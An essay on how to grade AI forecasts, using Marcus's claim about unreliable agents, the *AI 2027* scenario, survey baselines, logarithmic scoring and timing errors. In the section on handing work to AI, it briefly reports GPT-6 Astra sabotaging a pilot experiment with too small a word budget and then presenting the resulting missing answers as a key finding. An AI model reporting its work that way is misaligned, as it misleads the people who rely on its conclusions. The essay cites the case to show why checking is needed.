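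Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data of this kind with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that seems right about how reliable AI is in messy work. But researchers presumably also give agents some tasks that nobody could finish, an objection Naam includes among critics' replies. METR's tasks come with human attempts for comparison. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell from an internal failure rate how much better a person would have done.

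Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks, running every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 on that task, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

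Consistency stayed low, many models did worse after harmless changes of wording, and two years of releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. Marcus's supporters can fairly cite this study, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction holds if "unreliable" refers to the error rate. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1 for consistency, so the overall score can stay the same while the error rate falls. The study is better evidence about delegating work to agents, since someone who can't predict which jobs an agent will get wrong has to check all of them.

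Hallucinations need a separate criterion, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates but is useless. The test could be the share of factual answers that contain a hallucination, with refusals counted separately. The models' stated confidence is also relevant. Rabanser and colleagues found that it had come noticeably closer to the models' actual success rates, but that on the general assistant tasks the models had not become better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

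Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the burden of checking for them. However, after trying Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the gaps in its ability were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression of one model, but few people would have written it about the models of 2024.

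### Can people hand over the work?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure accompanies the finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had automated parts of AI research but "humans remain involved". It is weaker evidence of unreliability than it sounds, because a programmer may steer even a perfectly reliable agent if only the programmer knows what the program should do, rather than because the agent would otherwise go wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a similarly ambiguous remark from OpenAI that humans are "still central to AI development".

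Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a better test by giving AI models the kind of work its own staff do. Six models tried 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the items on the rubrics Epoch would apply to an employee. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected. Compounding applies here too, because an output with ten requirements, each with a 65% chance of success, would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

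One failure shows why checking is still necessary. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

Epoch also removed the task of making a basic chart from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one in one try most of the time, so Epoch has partly automated that step. Epoch was honest to report this, but if a test drops tasks once AI can do them, the result will be "not yet" for as long as any task is left. A marker should put the chart back in and count it as a success, though a narrow one by the rule above. Hong (2026) reached the same verdict in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, finding that none of six models, including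 the newest two, met the employee standard.

### Marking the readings at two dates

The weights below are again illustrative. Half of the error-rate reading's weight goes to METR's software tasks and half to real work at OpenAI, since Marcus's wording doesn't favour either.

| Reading | Weight | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error: the systems still make mistakes | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
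| Error rate: under 80% on two-hour tasks, METR's software tasks | 0.2 | 1 | 0, by extrapolation |
| Error rate: under 80% on two-hour tasks, real work at OpenAI | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand-over: people can't use the work unchecked | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth credit (s) | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The marks for 2025 are easy to assign. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August, and Opus 4.6, which came out after the deadline, reached only about an hour. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and had presumably done no better three months earlier. On handing over work, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport makes an exception for programming, where agents had become impressively good, but even there people generally reviewed the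 code.

Every reading gets the same mark, so the weights don't affect the 2025 score. Loose wording doesn't lower a prediction's score if the prediction comes true in every sense its author could have meant.

The December 2026 marks apply to the undated claim that AI "will remain unreliable". Marcus's 2025 list contains no predictions about 2026, so events this year can't lower its score. The zero is the least certain entry in the table. If METR's 80% horizon is actually below two hours, the score goes back to 1.0, and a marker who required 99% success would have given a 1.

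### When both camps make the same claim

Full marks for 2025 do little to show that Marcus understands AI better than his opponents, because some of the most extreme of them made the same prediction. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over programming and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. Its account of mid-2025 describes agents as impressive in theory "but in practice unreliable", with social media full of stories about bungled tasks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged this passage broadly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and added that coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable than it expected.

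A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one view over another. It is the outcome's probability on the first view divided by its probability on the second. Suppose the probability of unreliable agents in 2025 was 95% on Marcus's view and 90% on the view behind *AI 2027*. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who began with even odds between the two views should raise the probability of Marcus's view from 50% to about 51%.

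Marcus earns more credit for the same prediction when the rival view is more optimistic about agents. Newport quotes Altman's statement that 2025 might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. If someone with that view had given unreliable agents a probability of 40%, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.4, and a reader's confidence in Marcus's view would rise from 50% to about 70%. The 40% is a guess, since Altman said "may". Marcus therefore deserves some credit against the people who promoted 2025 as the year of the agent, and almost none against people who expected agents to stumble in 2025 and then improve very quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was somewhere between these two groups. He complained of overprediction in the industry and said that this would be the "Decade of the Agent".

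A marker comparing the camps should therefore look for claims on which they disagreed at the time. Marcus and *AI 2027* agreed about the agents of 2025 but disagreed about why those agents failed and how long they would go on failing. Marcus told Newport that the technology underlying the agents would never deliver what companies were promising, whereas *AI 2027* treats bungled tasks as a stage that lasts a few months.

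Their forecasts for 2027 come close to contradicting each other. In December 2025, Marcus predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, they all expected AI to become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

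## Weighting a claim by difficulty and stated confidence

Marcus's prediction that agents would be unreliable in 2025 earned full credit for truth, but it was an easy one to make for anyone who had tried an agent that January and doubted the problems would be fixed by the end of the year. Predictors can raise their hit rate by filling a list with claims like this.

Suppose a cautious predictor makes ten claims that informed people already think are 95% likely, and all ten come true. A bolder predictor makes ten claims that informed people think are 20% likely, and five come true. The cautious predictor has the higher hit rate, 100% compared with 50%, but readers learned almost nothing from those claims. The bolder predictor got five right when informed people would have expected two.

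Differences in question difficulty can easily hide differences in skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models as forecasters. The question accounted for about 85% of the variation in their scores, and the model for only 0.5%. Critics and boosters of AI choose their own questions, so differences in their raw hit rates may mostly reflect which questions they chose.

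A hit rate also ignores confidence. Someone who said "perhaps" and someone who said "certainly" lose the same amount when they are wrong.

### Scoring against a baseline

The usual way to include confidence is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports an average score of 0.217 for 743 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff. That is a little better than chance, but it is less impressive if the predictions were easy, and Prieto warns that staff may have picked easy ones.

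Brier scores also undervalue foresight about rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and so averages about 0.10 and appears clearly better.

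A logarithmic score measured against a baseline handles both problems, and it has room for truth credits between 0 and 1:

score = s × log₂(p/q) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here s is the truth credit. The stated confidence, p, is the probability the predictor gave the claim, either as a number or by implication. The baseline probability, q, is what informed people would have given it at the time. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so log₂ 2 is 1, log₂ 4 is 2 and log₂ 0.5 is −1. A predictor who gave a true claim twice the probability that informed people would have given it earns one point.

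A claim made with 90% confidence when informed people thought it a toss-up scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, if it comes true. If it fails, it scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. If it turns out half true, it scores the average of the two, −0.74.

| Stated confidence (p) | Baseline (q) | True (s = 1) | Half true (s = 0.5) | False (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.26 | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.85 | −0.74 | −2.32 |
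| 0.99 ("never") | 0.50 | +0.99 | −2.33 | −5.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | +2.17 | −0.42 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating what everyone believes scores zero whether the claim holds or fails, as the last row shows. "Never", read as 99% confidence, gains barely more points than 90% confidence when the claim holds and loses more than twice as many when it fails.

A truth credit of 0.5 means there is only an even chance that what the author meant came true. A half-true claim stated with 90% confidence therefore takes a loss for overconfidence. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a claim needs a truth credit of about 0.73 to break even.

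For a true claim, the score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio of 1.06 between Marcus and *AI 2027* on the agents of 2025 becomes 0.08 points, and the ratio of 2.4 against someone who expected agents to join the workforce becomes about 1.25. In the rare-events example, the two forecasters' gains are nearly equal under this score, at 0.29 points per rare event and 0.31 per coin toss, if the second forecaster's improvement came from well-calibrated forecasts of about 82%.

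Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same scale multiplied by 100, with q fixed at 50% for yes-or-no questions. Forecasters get the highest expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating lowers it. On the original scale, someone who believes a claim is 80% likely can expect 0.28 points for saying so, 0.21 for saying 90%, and a loss of 0.34 for saying 99%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

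Anyone who assigns 100% to a claim that turns out false loses infinitely many points, so stated probabilities need limits. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. For claims made in words, limits of 1% and 99% seem wide enough, since no ordinary phrase distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. The baseline q also needs a floor, of about 5%. A true claim made at 90% earns 4.2 points if q is 5% and 6.5 if q is 1%, and nobody can reconstruct old opinion well enough to tell those two baselines apart. Without the floor, one lucky guess could outweigh years of other predictions.

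### Matching the baseline to the readings

The baseline has to use the same readings of the claim as the truth credit, with the same weights. Otherwise a predictor can get credit for the easy reading at the odds set for the hard one.

The enthusiast's claim that by June 2025 image generators would have "mastered" drawing what people describe had three readings and a truth credit of 0.5. The baselines below are invented, but they reflect that informed people in 2022 would have thought the strict reading much less likely than the lenient one.

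| Reading | Weight | Result | Baseline for this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: any scene comes out right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Central: short scenes usually come out right at the first try | 0.3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lenient: short scenes come out right at least once in ten tries | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Weighted average | | s = 0.5 | q = 0.285 |

At 90% confidence, the enthusiast loses 0.59 points. If the marker keeps the truth credit s at 0.5 but takes q from the strict reading alone, because "mastered" sounds ambitious, the enthusiast gains 0.46 instead. If the marker also takes s from the lenient reading alone, the gain is 4.2. The claim and the evidence are the same in all three cases. A marker who drops an unscoreable reading from s must also drop it from q.

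### Estimating the baseline without hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to think it was always likely, so a marker shouldn't estimate q from memory. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which sorts forecasting questions by difficulty, calculates difficulty only from the forecasts, never from the outcome. For loosely worded claims, the nearest equivalent is to look for what other people predicted at the time.

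Surveys are the best source. AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the questions and early results, and Epoch AI analysed the final results. Five questions asked for the best score an AI system would reach on a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
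|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong engineer's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
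| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |

Respondents showed no general bias towards hype or caution. Some thought companies would keep quiet about high Cybench scores, since these would suggest that their models could help hackers. The organisers had also given 35% as the best Cybench score without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected companies to train hard for a benchmark they liked to advertise. Companies did, but scores rose less than those respondents expected.

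A median forecast is roughly the point where q is 50%. Judging by the survey, a January 2025 prediction that Cybench would pass 62% had about an even chance of being right, and a prediction that it would pass 80% had a lower chance. For thresholds far from the median, a marker can use the 80% intervals that some respondents supplied. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, so their widths were reasonable, although this is based on only five outcomes.

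Other questions asked directly for probabilities, which a marker can use as they are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. A predictor who gave each a 90% chance would earn 0.58, 0.47 and 1.58 points. The last score is disputable because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues then expected that question to end as ambiguous.

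#### Dates and crowds

The baseline can change within a day. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the middle of the survey, with a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. That score was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's account, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. A prediction that FrontierMath would reach 40% was therefore daring in early December but unremarkable in January. Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on pretty much every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 passed her forecast a week later.

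The baseline also depends on whom the marker counts as informed. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Those with the shortest timelines gave higher FrontierMath forecasts than the others. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the two groups did about equally well overall, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's baseline.

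Prediction markets and forecasting sites can provide a second opinion. At the end of 2024, many people were asking whether AI was "hitting a wall". One reading of the claim that it was is that no AI system would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025. A thinly traded market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, gave that outcome 19%. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) shows an estimate of 0.933 from 16 forecasters, which implies that the chance of that outcome was somewhat above half, say 55%. A critic who was 90% sure of it loses 3.0 points with the market's baseline and 2.2 with Metaculus'. If no system had reached 1, the critic would have earned 2.2 or 0.7 points. When sources disagree this much, publishing both scores is better than averaging them without saying so.

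For claims from 2022, a marker can use forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the baseline for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored far higher than participants expected on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The marker should still use the participants' low probabilities because they record what informed people believed, and scaling boosters who expected more in 2022 deserve the extra credit for disagreeing. For claims made now, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters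 Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public on AGI and on METR's time horizons.

Most loosely worded claims match no survey question, so the marker has to work from rival forecasts. If half of informed people at the start of 2025 had given unreliable agents a 90% chance and the other half 40%, q would be 65%, and Marcus would earn 0.55 points for 95% confidence. Published point forecasts also help, though less, because they come without probabilities. *AI 2027* expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project. Someone who predicted slower progress that spring was at least disagreeing with a prominent forecast.

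A language model is more useful for finding old forecasts than for estimating what people would have thought in 2022. Its training data probably covers what happened next, and instructing it to ignore this is unlikely to be enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims of AI forecasters matching the best humans come from tests on questions that had already resolved, and that live tests have not reliably reproduced these results.

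### Inferring confidence from words

Few of the famous predictions come with a probability, so someone has to infer p. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, developed a method for this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). They wanted to score published political forecasts with imprecise wording, such as one giving an Iranian cleric a "fair chance" of election.

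Researchers extracted 237 forecast events, in nearly the original wording, from 14 documents: nine from the intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. Readers then wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, researched whether each event had happened.

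Three people read all the documents. On the 201 events for which all three gave a number, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The most generous rater averaged 71% and the least generous 62%. When two raters both reached a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time.

The inferred probabilities were meaningful. Among the 187 events with a verdict, they differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For example, 41 of the 51 events (80%) that readers put at about 90% happened. Other researchers had found similar results when they asked political analysts for numbers directly.

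Lehner and colleagues also checked for hindsight bias. Readers saw 11 of the documents years after the events and three before them, and calibration was almost the same for both sets. That is reassuring, but the documents differed and the readers all came from one organisation. Readers are also much more likely to know how a famous AI prediction turned out than what happened in Sudan in 2007, so it would be safer to include some who don't follow AI.

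The gap between the most and least generous readers affects the score little in the middle of the probability scale but far more near the top. A failed claim with a baseline of 50% loses 0.79 points if its wording is read as 71% and 0.40 if it is read as 62%. The loss is 3.3 points at 95% and 5.6 at 99%.

#### How people read "likely"

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people what writers of intelligence reports meant by words such as "likely". The average answer was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely". Individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Critics of AI tend to say what is unlikely and boosters what is likely, so the confidence inferred from a critic's wording will often be less reliable than that inferred from a booster's.

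Experts don't agree either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is alarmingly high. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe or a sudden leap in ability "likely" may be using the word the same way. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" starts at 60% for NATO and at 66% for the UN's climate panel.

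Wintle and colleagues found that people read extreme phrases as milder than the official scale intends, assigning a higher probability to "almost no chance" and a lower one to "almost certainly." This is some evidence that ordinary readers wouldn't interpret "never" as expressing 99% confidence.

Language models could cheaply estimate how much confidence a claim's wording expresses. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions to 19 models and found that the models' numbers followed human norms closely but were somewhat high. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The greater danger is that a model's prior knowledge will bias its estimate. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models could report a speaker's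 confidence separately from their own. They found that models gave the same phrase a higher number when the speaker's statement agreed with the model's prior knowledge than when it didn't. If a model's training data shows that GPT-4 solved a problem, the model may therefore understate how confident a critic sounded in predicting that GPT-4 would fail. Replacing the ability in the sentence with a neutral placeholder should reduce this bias, but it would also remove some context.

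### Should rhetoric count as confidence?

Marcus said he could retire if language models ever stopped being weak at understanding the world, which, read literally, expresses near-certainty. But days later he put the odds of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning through scale at less than 20%, which suggests about 80% confidence in a closely related claim. With the truth credit of 0.44 from the worked example and an assumed baseline of 50%, he loses 0.4 points at 80% confidence and 2.7 at 99%, so most of the larger loss would come from reading his remark literally.

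There is a good case for scoring predictions at the confidence people state. Readers act on that confidence, and a predictor who writes "never" gets more attention than one who writes "probably not this decade". If the marker treats "never" as 80%, the predictor keeps the extra attention but gets a smaller penalty for being wrong, while a more careful rival who wrote "80%" gets no such reduction. The marker also can't safely assume that nobody could really have been so sure. Prieto reports that at Open Philanthropy, where staff wrote down numbers and had no audience to impress, predictions made with at least 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were only eight of them.

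However, essays and posts follow different conventions from forecasting tournaments. Editors write headlines, people exaggerate for fun, and de Freitas presumably didn't assign a probability to "The Game is Over!" before he posted it. Under a logarithmic score with a 50% baseline, one failed "never" cancels nearly six successful ones, so a record scored this way could reflect temperament more than knowledge of AI.

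The first argument seems stronger, but only for claims the author plainly meant to assert, not for slogans or jokes. If the author gave a number for the same or a nearly identical claim, it should take priority over tone. In Planned Obsolescence, for example, Cotra lists tasks that AI "probably" will or won't manage in 2026 and says she is about 80% sure of each. A bet is also evidence, though accepting one at even odds shows only that p was above 50%. Without a number or a bet, the marker can ask several readers to estimate p from the whole passage and average their answers.

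It also helps to calculate every score a second time with the same confidence, such as 90%, for every claim. If that changes who scores highest, the ranking depends on how confident the predictors sound, and readers should know that.

### When a simpler scheme is enough

Simpler schemes take less work and are sometimes good enough. The table applies five of them to the cautious and bold predictors from the start of the section, and to a third who makes the same bold claims with 99% confidence. Each safe claim that comes true earns 1 difficulty point, and each bold claim that comes true earns 4.

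| Scheme | Ten safe claims at 95%, all true | Ten bold claims at 50%, five true | Ten bold claims at 99%, five true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Difficulty points | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Average Brier score minus the baseline's (lower is better) | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Total logarithmic score against the baseline | 0.0 | +3.2 | −20.1 |

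Only the last two schemes rank the bold but measured predictor first and the overconfident one last. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a version of the Brier comparison, subtracting the score of the median of 11 recent forecasts by other people. Its penalties can't exceed one point per claim, which helps when p is a guess based on somebody's prose. But it still gives little credit for foreseeing rare events.

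Giving half credit for partial hits, as the State of AI Report does, is enough for forecasters to compare their own results from year to year, provided their claims stay about equally hard. It isn't enough to compare people who made different kinds of claims.

Difficulty points suit old claims for which no surveys or rival forecasts survive, and Arb's ratings from 1 to 5 are a workable scale. But if misses carry no penalty, points reward wild guessing, since one correct claim out of ten rated 5 earns as much as five correct claims rated 1. Dividing the points earned by the points available fixes this, but then someone who makes only safe claims can again score 100%. Reporting the hit rate separately for each level of difficulty avoids both problems.

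When two people have given probabilities for the same claim, comparing them doesn't require the baseline q. Subtracting one logarithmic score from the other cancels q, leaving a difference that depends only on s and the two probabilities. Metaculus uses this in its peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question.

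## Separating a correct mechanism from a wrong date

Experts whose forecasts fail often insist that only the date was wrong. Tetlock met this defence repeatedly while researching his 2005 book on expert political judgment, for which he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost 20 years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), an article by Tetlock and colleagues, describes two classic ways to rescue a belief, which are to claim that the event "either almost happened or will happen eventually".

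The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. For each question they spread ten points over three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who piece together many small ones. He used Bayes' theorem to work out how far each expert should have changed their mind after an event, given the odds they had set beforehand. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60% of it and hedgehogs 80%.

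In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte lists seven defences that the experts used when their forecasts failed. They said that they were nearly right, that only the date was wrong, that the test was flawed, that an outside shock interfered, that they had bad luck, that the future is hopelessly unpredictable, or that theirs was the safer mistake to make. Collins notes that experts commonly claimed near misses for themselves, but almost none thought a rival's failed forecast should get the same allowance.

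Tetlock adjusted the scores to test whether such defenses could explain the hedgehogs' poor results. Partial credit for claimed near misses helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses, but LeCompte reports that only "implausibly large adjustments" closed the gap. Adjusting for question difficulty helped both groups, and no reasonable bonus for correct bold forecasts made up for the bold ones that failed.

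An invented example shows how large such an adjustment has to be to close the gap between two forecasters. A hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance, a fox gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81 and 0.09. If the marker accepts that the event nearly happened and counts the outcome as 0.2 instead of 0, the scores become 0.49 and 0.01. The hedgehog matches the fox's score only if the marker counts the outcome as 0.6, giving more than half credit for an event that didn't happen.

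### When "wrong date" is a fair defence

The defence that a prediction got the mechanism right and only the date wrong is worthless if no future event could defeat it. In a 1968 book, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that India couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980. India's harvests soared and its population went on to double. In 2015, Ehrlich said of the book that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today" (quoted by Luu in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*). A forecaster who concedes nothing after 47 years has no timing claim left to grade.

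A predictor who wants credit for being right but early should give a new date and say what would count as a second failure. They should also point to some sign that the predicted process is under way. An AI system whose test score rose from 20% when the prediction came out to 70% at the deadline is better evidence for "late but coming" than one that stayed at 20%. A marker who accepts "late but coming" from a booster whose AGI date has passed must also accept it from a critic who expected progress to stop by then.

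*Forecasting Tournaments* points out that "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory, so a forecast with that condition is very hard to refute. A specific condition, such as "unless governments deliberately slow AI down", is fine if the predictor stated it beforehand and other people can check whether it held.

A prediction that misses its deadline is false, even if the predictor has a good defence. If someone said "by 2025" about something that happened in 2027, the claim's truth credit stays at 0. The marker records two separate marks beside it, one for the size of the timing error and one for the reason the predictor gave. Adding these to the truth credit would credit the predictor twice for the same claim, or in effect remove the deadline.

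### Measuring how wrong a date was

Counting the years between the predicted and actual dates is too harsh on long forecasts. A three-year error is serious if the predictor expected to wait two years, but minor if they expected to wait thirty. It is better to compare the two waits as a ratio, both counted from the day of the prediction:

timing error = | ln(actual wait / predicted wait) |

The vertical bars mean that the marker ignores any minus sign, so an event that takes twice as long as predicted gets the same error as one that takes half as long.

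| Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 2 years | 5 years | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 years | 8 years | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 years | 4 years | 1.00 | 0 |

Luu imagines futurists defending their record by saying that a quarter of their predictions came true and "just took two to twenty times longer" than expected. On a natural-log scale, those errors range from 0.69 to 3.00, and marking them all as "late" hides most of the difference. Luu adds that futurists often overstate such a record as "the things I said would happen happened". Kurzweil's admirers cite 86% accuracy for a set of predictions that Luu, judging them as written, found to be 7% accurate.

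Readers who prefer a mark between 0 and 1 can divide the shorter wait by the longer one, which gives 0.3 for the first row of the table and 0.4 for the second. The marker should keep the plus or minus sign in a separate column, because someone who always predicts too early a date has a different fault from someone who errs both ways. The sign also matters to planners, since an ability that arrives seven years early leaves less time to prepare than one that arrives late.

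A vague date should be scored across a range of plausible readings. In June 2022, Alexander expected image generators to stop mixing up the parts of a scene within "a few months". By his own final grading, the first model good enough to win his bet with Vitor appeared about 30 months later. The vagueness hardly matters here because the timing error is large under either reading, at 1.61 if "a few" means six months and 2.30 if it means three.

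#### Events that haven't happened, and claims with no date

If an event is overdue, the marker can calculate the minimum error. A two-year prediction still unfulfilled after five years has an error of at least 0.92, and that minimum grows every year. If the predicted wait isn't over, the marker can't score the date yet.

Overdue predictions have to stay in the record. Leaving them out until they come true would make the most over-optimistic people look more accurate than they were, because their worst errors take longest to resolve. Averages are awkward to use because an overdue prediction's error is still growing, so only its minimum is known. A median works better because further delay doesn't change it once the overdue prediction's minimum error is above the median.

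A claim with no date gets no timing mark. Arb Research sensibly assumed horizons to decide which undated claims were due, but a timing error calculated from an assumed horizon would mostly measure the marker's guess. A prediction that something will never happen has no predicted wait either, so if it does happen, that counts against the prediction's truth credit and its confidence but adds no timing error.

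"No earlier than 2028" sets only the earliest date for an event. The prediction has a timing error if the event happens in 2026, but it is consistent with an event in 2050. Such a claim is easy to satisfy if the limit is early enough, so the baseline probability matters a great deal.

### AI 2027's first report card

The superintelligence scenario *AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for its timing to be graded much more finely. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The group had earlier described its method, which was to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

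For each number in the scenario, the group estimated a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means progress is as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. If the scenario has AI reaching some level after eight months and it takes sixteen, the pace is 0.5. This is again the shorter wait divided by the longer one, so a pace converts directly into a timing error.

Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that speed, everything takes 1.54 times as long as the scenario said, a timing error of 0.43. Different ways of combining the categories gave between 58% and 66%. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

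Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have raised the pace to 75%, with a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project rejected this because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. It averaged within each category first because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve. This seems right, since if the seven computing predictions had all been exactly on pace, an overall average of 75% would mean the other eight averaged only 53%. It also helps that the group chose the less flattering figure, though it would have been better to fix the weights in April 2025. Some categories, such as company revenues and valuations, aren't about what AI can do.

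SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. From a starting score of 72%, AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points by mid-2025.

The result for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction the marker uses. The 80% horizon for coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group had published, which contained an error. A marker should use the published graph, because readers saw that one, and report the corrected figure next to it. Otherwise predictors could change their forecasts after learning the answer.

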